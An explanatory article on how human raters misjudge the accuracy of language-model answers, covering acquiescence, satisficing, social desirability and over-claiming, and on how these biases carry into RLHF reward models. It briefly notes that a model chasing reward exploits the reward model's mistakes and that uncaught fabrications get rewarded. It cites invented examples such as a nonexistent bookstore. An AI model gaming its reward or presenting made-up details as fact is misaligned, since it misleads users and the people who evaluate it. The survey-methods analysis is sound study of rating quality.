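# Rater bias in judging the accuracy of AI answers, and whether feedback can reduce fabrication without rewarding confidence

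## How human ratings of model answers are collected and used

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text in reply to a question or request. For most requests, no automatic check can tell good replies from bad ones, so developers pay people to read and judge the replies, or ask ordinary users to rate them with a click. Research papers call these people raters, annotators or labelers. Developers use the ratings to decide which of two models is better and to train new models, so a mistake that raters make often enough can change how a model writes.

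The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a designer has to write the rule for giving rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that this rule is hard to write when nobody can define success formally. It is hard to define "a helpful answer", for example. RLHF replaces the written rule with one learned from people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one of a larger set of training methods, some of which need no raters because a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. RLHF still dominates training for style and for preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

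### Four ways to rate an answer

One example can illustrate all the formats. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for invented content, describes a user who asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong. The model replies that the shop is known for its unique collections of novels.

In yes/no error marking, the form names a kind of error and the rater ticks whether the answer contains it. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave raters a list of such errors. The accuracy question was "Is the response factually incorrect (regardless of what the request said)?", and the form told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A rater who does this finds no Storyhouse and ticks yes. Raters earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median rater earned over £13 an hour, which means spending less than three minutes reading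 both answers and going through the whole list.

On a 1-to-5 scale, raters give each answer one overall number. Hosking and his co-authors had a separate group of raters score answers from "very bad" to "very good" by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining that they had sent the request themselves. The Storyhouse answer might get a 4 from someone who enjoyed reading it and a 1 from someone who looked the shop up, and the number alone would not show why. Written definitions of the steps help only partly. In Lambert's sample scale, the lowest score covers answers that are "incorrect or unhelpful", so a false answer and a useless one can get the same score. Some forms combine the two formats. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later work, collected a quality score from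 1 to 7 and a series of yes/no marks, including one for made-up information.

The third format is a choice between two answers. Suppose the second answer reads, "I can't find a bookstore of that name in Hong Kong." The rater picks whichever is better. On some forms the rater can declare a tie, and on others the rater marks how much better the winner is on a scale of five or eight steps, though developers commonly reduce even the eight-step scale to a win or loss before training. Ouyang and his colleagues sped up the work by having raters rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs from a single request. The winning answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be false.

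Most chatbot users have seen the thumbs up or down format. It takes one click, and the user rates a single answer without comparing it with another. Someone planning a trip to Hong Kong would probably give a thumbs up to an answer recommending Storyhouse, and learn the truth some weeks later, after the rating had been stored.

### From ratings to a trained model

OpenAI's 2022 procedure is still the standard way to explain how human ratings are collected and used. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, then took the following steps.

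1. The contractors wrote model answers to requests, and the researchers trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 requests.
2. The trained model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and the contractors ranked them. On these rankings the researchers trained a reward model: a second language model, altered so that it reads a request with an answer and puts out a single number, the score it predicts raters would favour.
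3. The first model then answered about 31,000 further requests with no human looking on. The reward model scored each answer, and the training procedure adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its state after step 1, since a model that chases the score too hard begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated, with new ratings of the improved model's answers.

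The link between choices and scores in step 2 is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of pairwise contests. It gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a penalty, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%.

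In the bookstore example, if 73 of 100 raters prefer the description of Storyhouse to the admission that no such shop turned up, the description scores about one point higher. The formula has no term for whether the shop exists. A perfect reward model would predict raters' choices perfectly, but in practice the predictions are rough. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of raters whose comparisons were used in training with 72% accuracy, and those of other raters with 70%. Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. The OpenAI team told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

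### Fabrication and its neighbours

A fabrication is a specific detail, such as a name, figure, quotation or source, that a model made up and presents as fact. Storyhouse is one example, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another: "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", where both the animal and the event are invented. Most of the literature uses the broader term "hallucination", whose definition is disputed. Bang and colleagues, for instance, measure hallucination against the model's training data and the text it was given. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place, they would count the answer as wrong but not as a hallucination. Raters have no access to the training data, so they see only a false statement.

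Misreporting a supplied text is a different failure. If a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary places it in Rome, anyone with both texts can see the contradiction. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), which gives this example, notes that such contradictions are often easier to detect than invented additions, which tend to require outside knowledge to detect. A misreported answer can also be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, but the model answers 1998, which is the correct year.

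Answers can also contain errors of reasoning. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists logical inconsistency, in which the steps of an answer contradict one another, as a separate type. An answer that quotes three prices correctly but adds them up wrongly contains no made-up source or misread document, and a rater who takes the time can find the error by redoing the sum.

These distinctions matter because they determine what a rater needs in order to spot the error. OpenAI's early result is encouraging for the easiest case, tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Raters, who had that text in front of them, found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and in 21% of the answers from the model trained with human feedback. With a question like the one about Storyhouse, raters have nothing to compare the answer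 with unless they look for a source themselves.

### What "confidence" can mean

The word "confidence" can refer to at least three things, which don't always occur together. One is assertiveness, meaning how sure an answer sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be right. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) treats assertiveness as a matter of wording, such as the difference between "it is certain that" and "there is a possibility that", and separates it from the probabilities inside the model while it generates text. Hosking and his co-authors had raters score assertiveness from 1 to 5, as they would any other quality.

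A model can give a probability that its answer is right, as in "I am 90% sure". Calibration is the match between these stated probabilities and the share of answers that are right. Measuring it takes many answers and someone who knows which are right. A model that gives 60% confidence and is right six times in ten is well calibrated, even though it is often wrong. If it were right nineteen times in twenty at that confidence, it would be badly calibrated because it would be underconfident.

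The confidence stated in an early language model's answer could be far from its accuracy. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) inserted the words "I'm 90% sure it's" just before the model's answer to a trivia question, and the answer was right 57% of the time. Because the researchers supplied the words, the result is better evidence of how loosely such a phrase was tied to accuracy than of what a model would claim on its own. Confidence expressed without a number is even harder to score. "Probably" has no agreed value, so *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) treats each phrase as a distribution of probabilities instead of one fixed number.

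Training can change any of these without changing the others. Firmer wording, for example, makes an answer more assertive without changing its accuracy. A rater who reads one answer at a time sees the wording first, but only experiments can show how much it affects their judgement.

### Errors caught, errors missed

Two rates describe how well raters judge accuracy. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that they mark as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that they mark as wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and the raters have a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

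| | Marked wrong | Marked right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Answer is right | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The raters report an error rate of 12%, while the true one is 20%. In general, with true error rate e, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

rated error rate = d × e + f × (1 − e)

Very different raters can therefore produce the same rated error rate. Raters with a detection rate of 60% and no false alarms again produce a rate of 12%. So do raters with a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, but two thirds of the answers they mark wrong are right.

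Rater errors can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong, but raters catch only 20% of these errors because they are harder to spot. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, raters flag 60 wrong answers and 35 right ones as errors. The reported error rate is then 9.5%, so the second model scores better than the first despite being less accurate. In the extreme case where raters flag right and wrong answers at the same rate, the reported error rate stays the same however much the model's accuracy changes.

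Real detection rates can be lower than the 40% assumed in the table. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters who had been instructed to look things up marked factual errors in 4.3% of the answers that models had written without instructions about tone. The researchers carefully checked a subset and found errors in 20.3%. If the subset is representative, the raters caught at most about a fifth of the wrong answers, and fewer if some of their marks were false alarms. This estimate is rough because the two percentages cover different sets of answers and the researchers concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

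For training, the most important number in the table is the 120 wrong answers marked right. If those marks are used as the reward, training makes answers like these more likely. It also pushes the model away from the 80 errors that raters caught and from 40 correct answers that they marked wrong. More ratings from the same raters would not help with the 120, because training can penalize only errors that someone notices.

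## Acquiescence, shortcuts and the wording of the question

A rating form is a short questionnaire, so raters make some of the same errors as people answering opinion polls. The wording and order of questions can change what people report even when their opinions stay the same. Survey researchers use the term response bias for a systematic gap between what people report and what they believe or what is true.

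### Four steps in answering, and how people skip them

*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) draws on a model by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski that divides answering a question into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and reporting. Suppose a rater has to say whether the description of Storyhouse, the invented Hong Kong bookstore, is factually incorrect. She first works out what the question means, for instance whether a missing detail counts as incorrect. Then she recalls what she knows about bookstores in Hong Kong, or runs a search, and uses the result to decide whether the description is false. Finally, she reports her decision on the form. She can easily choose the wrong option at this stage, because "yes" means that something is wrong.

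Jon Krosnick, a social psychologist at Stanford and one of Saris's co-authors, argued in 1991 that many people don't take all of these steps carefully. They satisfice, giving an answer that seems good enough instead of doing the mental work the question requires. In the mild form, a person rushes through every step and settles for the first acceptable answer. In the strong form, the person skips retrieval and judgement and picks whatever looks reasonable from the wording alone.

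In Krosnick's theory, satisficing has three causes: a difficult task, low ability to do it, and low motivation. Fact-checking a model's answer can involve all three. Searching takes time, the rater may know little about the subject, and a rater paid per answer earns more per hour by not searching.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites survey research in which respondents deliberately gave incorrect answers to shorten the survey. A rating form that demands an explanation for every reported error gives raters the same incentive, since they finish sooner if they report no errors.

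### Why some people say yes

Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" regardless of the question's content. A person who acquiesces might agree with both "I rarely feel sad" and "I often feel sad", even though the statements contradict each other. According to Saris and his co-authors, more than a hundred studies have found this tendency in some respondents, and three competing explanations each have some evidence.

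One explanation for acquiescence is personality, since some people are polite, dislike friction and agree with most things. Another is deference, since a statement on a form can look like the researcher's opinion, and respondents who see the researcher as an expert or a social superior may go along with it. Krosnick's explanation is that agreeing is a shortcut. People who test a claim tend to look for reasons it might be true before reasons it might be false, so a person who stops early has found only reasons to agree.

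If raters tend to agree because they have polite personalities, the tendency should show up in everything they do, and a developer could estimate it for each rater and subtract it. If agreeing is instead a shortcut, it should become more common as the answers get harder to check and the rater gets tired, so one correction per rater would not be enough.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that Krosnick estimated the effect at around 10%. Researchers commonly measure it by giving opposite statements to two random groups. In an example from Saris and his co-authors, one group says whether they agree that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and the other says whether they agree that doctors rarely do. If nobody acquiesced, the share agreeing with "usually" should equal the share disagreeing with "rarely". The test is a little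 rough, because someone who thinks doctors do this half the time could reasonably disagree with both statements.

### Asking about the quality itself

An item-specific question offers answers on the scale the researcher cares about. For example, it asks people to rate their health from excellent to bad instead of asking whether they agree that their health is excellent. Respondents then don't have to translate their judgment into a level of agreement, and their answers are easier to interpret. A person who disagrees that her health is fair may be in better or worse health than that. Similarly, a rater who disagrees that an answer is "mostly accurate" may have found many errors or none.

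Saris and his co-authors compared the two formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people in many countries. Respondents answered questions on the same topic in two formats about an hour apart, which was long enough for most of them to forget their first answer. The researchers then split each answer into parts:

answer = h × (systematic part) + random error

systematic part = v × (opinion) + m × (effect of the format)

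When every variable except the random error is standardized, h² is the question's reliability and v² is its validity. The product of the two is the question's quality, the share of the variation in answers that comes from variation in the opinion itself. A quality of 1 would mean that neither chance nor the format influenced the answers. These are the average qualities for three questions about doctors in 14 countries.

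| Topic | Item-specific | Agree/disagree, "usually" | Agree/disagree, "rarely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Discussing a treatment before deciding | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Keeping the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

For two of the topics, the item-specific question was about twice as good as the better agree/disagree version. Most of the loss came from low validity, meaning that the format itself influenced the answers. Acquiescence would have this effect, but so would other habits in how people use the scale, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

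The last row matters most for rating accuracy. The researchers suspect that the item-specific question did badly there because patients don't know what their doctors keep from them. Raters of factual answers often lack the knowledge they need too, and better wording can't supply it.

Another experiment used a scale close to the ones on accuracy forms. People rated statements about their own jobs from "not at all true" to "very true", and also rated the jobs directly, for instance from "not at all varied" to "very varied". Across ten countries, average quality was about 0.6 for the truth scale and 0.8 for the direct questions. Belgium was an exception, with around 0.9 for the truth scale and near 0.5 for the direct questions. This time the truth scale's lower average quality came from random error and hardly at all from the format's systematic influence, so acquiescence explains it poorly.

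Adding answer options does not seem to fix the agree/disagree format. In a later experiment on attitudes to immigration, Saris and his co-authors found that a four-option item-specific question beat agree/disagree scales with five and seven options. Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales* likewise reports that agree/disagree scales with more options were no better than the usual five-point one. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions*, also recommend item-specific questions after reviewing the research. The case for these questions is strong in surveys of opinions and experiences, although earlier and smaller comparisons gave mixed results. An accuracy form could use an item-specific question by asking how many of the claims in an answer are false, with options from "none" upwards. The survey experiments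 did not involve checking a text, so any estimate of how much this would improve ratings of model answers is a guess.

### True-or-false questions about facts

Survey questions about whether a factual claim is true are closer to the rater's task. In a 2023 study, *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts asked about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts in the United States and China. They wrote each claim in two versions, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump", and showed each respondent one of them at random. Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected an error in the study in a paper with the same title.

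The original and negated versions of a claim should have given the same estimate of how many people believed it, but the estimates were often very different. One true claim was that the FBI director had told Congress about new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016. About 64% of respondents endorsed the original claim, but only 22% rejected the negated version. Paying people for correct answers did not solve the problem.

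Hill and Roberts proposed a simple correction. If b is the share of people who believe the claim and δ is the yes-tendency, then

estimate from the original claim = b + δ

estimate from the negated claim = b − δ

The average of the two estimates is b, and half the gap between them is δ. In the FBI example, b is 43% and δ is 21 percentage points. This works only if the tendency to say yes is equally strong in both versions, which Hill and Roberts did not test.

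The size of the gap depends heavily on who answers. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated the American experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people from Lucid, the original platform, and 3,036 from a panel with a better record for response quality. The average gap between the two versions was 14.7 percentage points in the original data, 11.7 in the repeat on Lucid and 4.9 in the other panel.

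The same study explains why acquiescence appeared to be strongest among the most educated in Hill and Roberts's corrected data, the opposite of what earlier surveys had found. A survey vendor had entered 14 people's education level as −3105, and the pattern appeared once Hill and Roberts removed these values, which they had not noticed at first. Cruz and his co-authors saw the pattern again on Lucid but not in the better panel. They concluded that it came from inattentive respondents and from people who lied about having a degree. Attention checks, test questions meant to catch careless respondents, reduced the false pattern on Lucid but did not remove it.

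These results suggest that shortcuts explain much of the gap. Politeness seems unlikely to fall by more than half from one online panel to another, and Cruz and his co-authors found little evidence that educated respondents were deferring to the researchers. A gap of about five points remained even among the better respondents, so careful recruitment probably reduces acquiescence in raters without eliminating it. The survey respondents were also answering from memory, and raters who look things up should have less need to guess.

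### What reversing the question can and can't fix

In an artificial example, 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Raters know the truth about 500 of the answers, 100 wrong and 400 right, and report it correctly. They know nothing about the other 500, so they guess, saying "yes" to 60% of them whichever question is on the form.

If the question is "Is it incorrect?", the raters report the 100 errors they know about and say "yes" to 300 of the answers they are guessing about, so they report 400 errors, or 40%. If the question is "Is it accurate?", a "no" reports an error. The raters still report the 100 known errors but say "no" to only 200 of the answers they are guessing about, so they report 300 errors, or 30%.

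| | "Is it incorrect?" | "Is it accurate?" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers reported as wrong | 160 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Right answers reported as wrong | 240 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| Reported error rate | 40% | 30% |

Averaging the two rates gives 35%, which is what raters would report if they guessed "yes" and "no" equally often. The yes-tendency has gone, but the estimate is still far above the true 20% because the guessing remains. In general, if e is the true error rate, k the share of answers that raters know about and y the share of "yes" among their guesses, then

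rate from "Is it incorrect?" = k × e + (1 − k) × y

rate from "Is it accurate?" = k × e + (1 − k) × (1 − y)

average = k × e + (1 − k) / 2

A developer who knew that k was one half could calculate the true error rate by subtracting 0.25 from 0.35, the average of the two reported rates, and dividing by 0.5, which gives 20%. But the developer can't work out k from the reported rates alone. Raters who knew the truth about three quarters of the answers and said "yes" to 70% of the rest would also report 40% and 30% if the true error rate were 30%. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check a sample of the answers independently.

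Hill and Roberts's correction has the same limit if some respondents guess. Their b is what people would report without the yes-tendency, including any remaining guesses. This may be acceptable for a pollster who wants to know what the public would say, but it is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know how many answers are wrong.

### Saying yes and believing the answer

Acquiescence is a tendency to say yes to the question on the form, which is different from believing the claims in the model's answer. The two can bias ratings in opposite directions. Hosking et al. asked raters whether a response was incorrect, so acquiescence would have raised the number of reported errors, yet the raters reported far too few.

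Something else must have outweighed any tendency to say yes. Raters may have accepted claims they couldn't judge. If the raters in the example accept all 500 answers they know nothing about, they report only the 100 errors they know of. The reported error rate is then 10% with either question, so a developer who compared the two might wrongly conclude that the ratings were sound.

Raters may also report few errors because they are saving effort. On a form that lists possible errors, a rater can finish by ticking nothing, so the shortcut there may be leaving the form blank instead of agreeing. The low number of reported errors fits both this explanation and sincere belief in the false answers. Better pay or a shorter form might help if raters are saving effort, but raters who believe a false answer would need evidence against it.

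The choice of question still matters. With "Is it accurate?", a rater who tends to agree and a rater who trusts the answer both say "yes", so both tendencies hide errors. With "Is it incorrect?", acquiescence favours "yes" and trust favours "no", so the two may partly cancel. The number of answers marked wrong could then be about right even if raters had marked many wrong answers as correct and many correct ones as wrong, which would make the ratings poor training data.

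Language models that serve as judges may not share the human tendency towards acquiescence. Braun found that five models, all since superseded, mostly leaned towards "no" in English, even when "no" meant agreeing, and showed no clear pattern in German or Polish. The models were classifying legal texts, so how they lean when they judge another model's accuracy is still unknown.

### Order, scale ends and "don't know"

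A rater choosing between two answers has no statement to agree with, but the order of the answers can still influence the choice. A satisficing rater may read the first answer properly, find it acceptable and only skim the second. Developers can balance this by showing each answer first in half of the comparisons. The order of questions also matters. In an earlier experiment cited by Kern and colleagues, raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came before one about offensive language, and 39.3% when it came after.

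Some raters also tend to choose the ends of a scale, which is called extreme responding, while others tend to choose the middle, which is called midpoint responding. Two raters who notice the same small slip in an answer may give it a 5 and a 3. If each rater scores both models being compared, these habits affect both models alike, but if the raters score different models, the habits can look like a difference in quality. The labels can cause confusion too. Saris and his co-authors note that some people use "strongly" to describe an extreme opinion and others to say how sure they are. A rater who strongly disagrees that an answer is accurate may have found many errors, or may be certain about one.

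A middle score can also mean "no idea", unless the form offers that option separately. In the worked example, if raters chose "don't know" for the 500 answers they couldn't judge, the other 500 would contain 100 errors, which gives the correct rate of 20%. This works because the half they know about is representative. In practice, raters probably know more about familiar subjects, where models may make fewer mistakes, and some will claim knowledge they lack. The option doesn't eliminate acquiescence either. In the better panel that Cruz and his co-authors used, the gap between wordings was largest when the form included "Not sure".

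### How the form changes the labels and the model

Kern and his co-authors tested whether such effects also affect models trained on ratings. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and randomly assigned each to one of five forms. The raters marked whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five groups rated the same 3,000 tweets using the same definitions, and each tweet received three ratings per form.

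The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model often used to sort texts into categories, on the ratings from each form. They tested every copy on the combined ratings from all five forms. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive labels and the share of negative labels that the model predicted correctly.

| Form | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech | Model score, offensive | Model score, hate speech |
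|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

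Raters used each label least often when both appeared on a single screen, which the researchers suspect is the most common design. Raters may have ticked one label and moved on without considering the other. They may also have focused on the difference between the labels because they saw them side by side. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not including a version with the labels in reverse order. If the first explanation is right, it would also apply to error checklists, and asking about each kind of error separately should produce more reports.

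Raters who went through their tweets twice marked fewer of them as offensive when the offensiveness question came in the second round. Tiredness might explain this, though Kern and his co-authors did not test that. The same thing could happen with an accuracy question at the end of a long form.

The effects on the trained models were modest, at most three percentage points in the averages above. The models' individual predictions also differed. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen ratings agreed less with the other four than those four agreed with one another. The groups of raters would have disagreed somewhat even with identical forms, because they were different people, but the random assignment makes chance an unlikely explanation for the largest gaps in the share of tweets each group marked.

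None of the five forms was clearly best, and there was no agreed truth about which tweets were hateful. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts raters' marks, not whether those marks were right. Kern and his co-authors caution that they studied only English tweets and American raters. They suggest using several forms in one project so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of a single design. They also note, from earlier survey research, that questions of fact may be less sensitive to wording than questions of opinion. The effects on accuracy ratings could therefore be smaller.

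### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Some ratings may not express a judgement at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for such answers, which people give despite having no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings used to train language models contain non-attitudes too. They distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

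They looked for signs of both in two existing collections of ratings. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a request to a chatbot is. They used a program to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

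They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of his or her own pairs. That figure fits the overall 20% only if the more consistent raters contributed far more pairs than the others, so it is a poor measure of the collection as a whole.

Ghafouri and his co-authors examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which a person had scored the same exchange more than once. One rater had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to cases already known to be inconsistent, not to all ratings. The classification also relied on judgement about whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about. A rater's score for a greeting might have depended on what he or she had just read, which would make it unstable but not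 random.

The PluriHarms analysis covered seven pairs of requests and 100 raters. The researchers considered three of the pairs to have the same meaning in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired scores for these differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request with much the same aim. In each of the other four pairs, one request was meant to be clearly more harmful, but it scored more than 15 points lower than the other in 7.9% of the paired scores.

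Random inconsistency didn't average out in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, though. Someone who gives nearly every request a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference.

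Ghafouri and his co-authors argue against inattention as the explanation, because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and content of the items. This evidence calls for caution, since passing such checks did not guarantee careful answers on Lucid. The researchers also found that raters' background and personality predicted almost none of their inconsistency, so a developer could not simply screen out unreliable raters in advance.

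Both collections concern preference and harm, where people can change their minds without making a mistake, but a claim is true or false whatever the rater thinks of it. Repeating some items would still help identify raters who guess, since their answers should change, but not a rater who believes the same false claim every time. Ghafouri and his co-authors acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which can't detect people who consistently misunderstand a form's questions. They also leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

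## Social desirability: answering so as to look competent and agreeable

People who answer without having an opinion may want to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, citing Krosnick. Both motives are forms of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others or to oneself. Respondents in the earliest American National Election Studies overstated voter turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a 2007 review by Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan, found that misreporting on sensitive topics is common. Between 30% and 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it.

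### Fooling others and fooling oneself

In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided social desirability bias into two components, impression management and self-deception. In impression management, a person knows the true answer but deliberately gives a better-looking one, as when a rater says she checked an answer but never opened a search page. In self-deception, the person believes the flattering answer. For example, a rater might sincerely think he knows Hong Kong well enough to spot a fake bookstore, and approve the description of Storyhouse on that basis.

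In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, Paulhus tested this division in two studies with 511 undergraduates and found that the common desirability questionnaires measured two main things, which matched his components. A third study compared anonymous with public answers and found that scores rose most in public on the scales tied most closely to impression management. Paulhus advised researchers to correct personality questionnaires for impression management but not for self-deception. That advice would not suit accuracy ratings, because a rater who sincerely overrates his knowledge still accepts false answers.

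The Paulhus lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* describes a later scheme that also separates agentic content (seeming capable) from communal content (seeming agreeable). Raters can be tempted to look capable by claiming to know a subject, or to look agreeable by giving the verdict the developer seems to want.

### Questionnaires that measure the bias

The Marlowe-Crowne scale of 1960 has 33 true-or-false statements, according to Wikipedia's *Social-desirability bias*. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one of them: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Few people can truthfully say this, so someone who claims many such virtues gets a high score.

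The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding measures the two components separately. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) used a version with 60 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, in *The Over-Claiming Technique*. Twenty statements are about virtues that people sincerely exaggerate, twenty about faults they deny, and twenty about impression management. Only the two most extreme ratings count towards the score, because extreme answers are more likely to be distorted.

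Neither questionnaire separates flattering self-descriptions that are false from those that are true. Paulhus and his co-authors give the example of a person who denies ever swearing, who may be lying or may not swear. A developer who gave raters either questionnaire would learn which of them describe themselves very favorably, but not which of them approve false AI answers.

### What makes people more candid

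Tourangeau and Yan describe misreporting as largely situational, depending on whether people have anything embarrassing to report and on how the survey is designed. One common way to reduce it is to let people fill in the form without an interviewer. Switching the form from paper to a computer seems to help a little more. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, a meta-analysis by Gnambs and Kaspar, combined 460 effect sizes from surveys of 125,672 people and found more reporting of sensitive behaviour on computers. Raters of model answers usually work alone at a computer already, so neither change would help much. Promises of confidentiality have mixed effects, since they can make people more trusting or more suspicious.

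Indirect questions hide each person's answer but still reveal the total. In one version, called randomized response, 1,000 raters each toss a coin in private. Those who get heads report "I skipped the search" whatever they did, and those who get tails tell the truth. If 700 raters report skipping, about 500 of them did so because of the coin. The other 200 come from the 500 who answered truthfully, so the estimated share who skipped is

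(0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 40%

A developer could use this to find out how common skipping the search is. It wouldn't identify the ratings that nobody checked, and it fails if raters who did search refuse to say they skipped it when the coin flip requires that answer.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Over-claiming experiments avoid the problem of the honest non-swearer by asking about things that nobody can know. Paulhus and his co-authors listed 150 names and terms from ten fields, with 12 real items and 3 invented ones in each. The physical sciences items, for example, include the real term "hydroponics" and the invented term "cholarine". People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well), and any rating above 0 for an invented item is an over-claim.

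In the first main study, 137 students at a Canadian university claimed at least some familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. The researchers calculated two scores for each student. The accuracy score was

accuracy = z(share of real items claimed) − z(share of invented items claimed)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With the average shares above, this gives −0.15 − (−0.67) = 0.52, and a student who claimed real and invented items equally often would score 0. The bias score measured how readily a student claimed items of both kinds.

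Students with higher accuracy scores did better on an intelligence test. Those with higher bias scores were more narcissistic and scored higher on self-deception about their virtues, but not on impression management. So most over-claimers probably believed what they said when nothing was at stake. A small preliminary study suggests the over-claiming was not acquiescence, because reversing the direction of the rating scale for one field left its correlations with the others unchanged.

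In the second study, a random selection of 239 students read a warning that some of the items did not exist, while the rest read that some items were very difficult. The warned students over-claimed less, but the researchers counted only those who had noticed the warning, who may have been more careful people anyway. More narcissistic students were more likely to say afterwards that they had seen the warning, whether or not their sheet contained it. Raters' answers about whether they have read the guidelines may be unreliable for the same reason.

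In the third study, 76 students answered twice, first under instructions to be honest and then under instructions to make the best impression they could. They over-claimed more the second time, even though their answers were anonymous and they knew that some items were invented. This shows that people can exaggerate their knowledge on purpose, but not how often they do so without being told to.

Storyhouse resembles one of the invented items, but rating an answer differs from rating one's own familiarity, and a rater can look the shop up. A developer could easily copy the warning by telling raters that some answers contain made-up details. This might raise the detection rate, but it might also raise the false-alarm rate, since the bias score covers real items as well as invented ones, and warned raters could become more suspicious of true but obscure details.

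### Politeness to a computer

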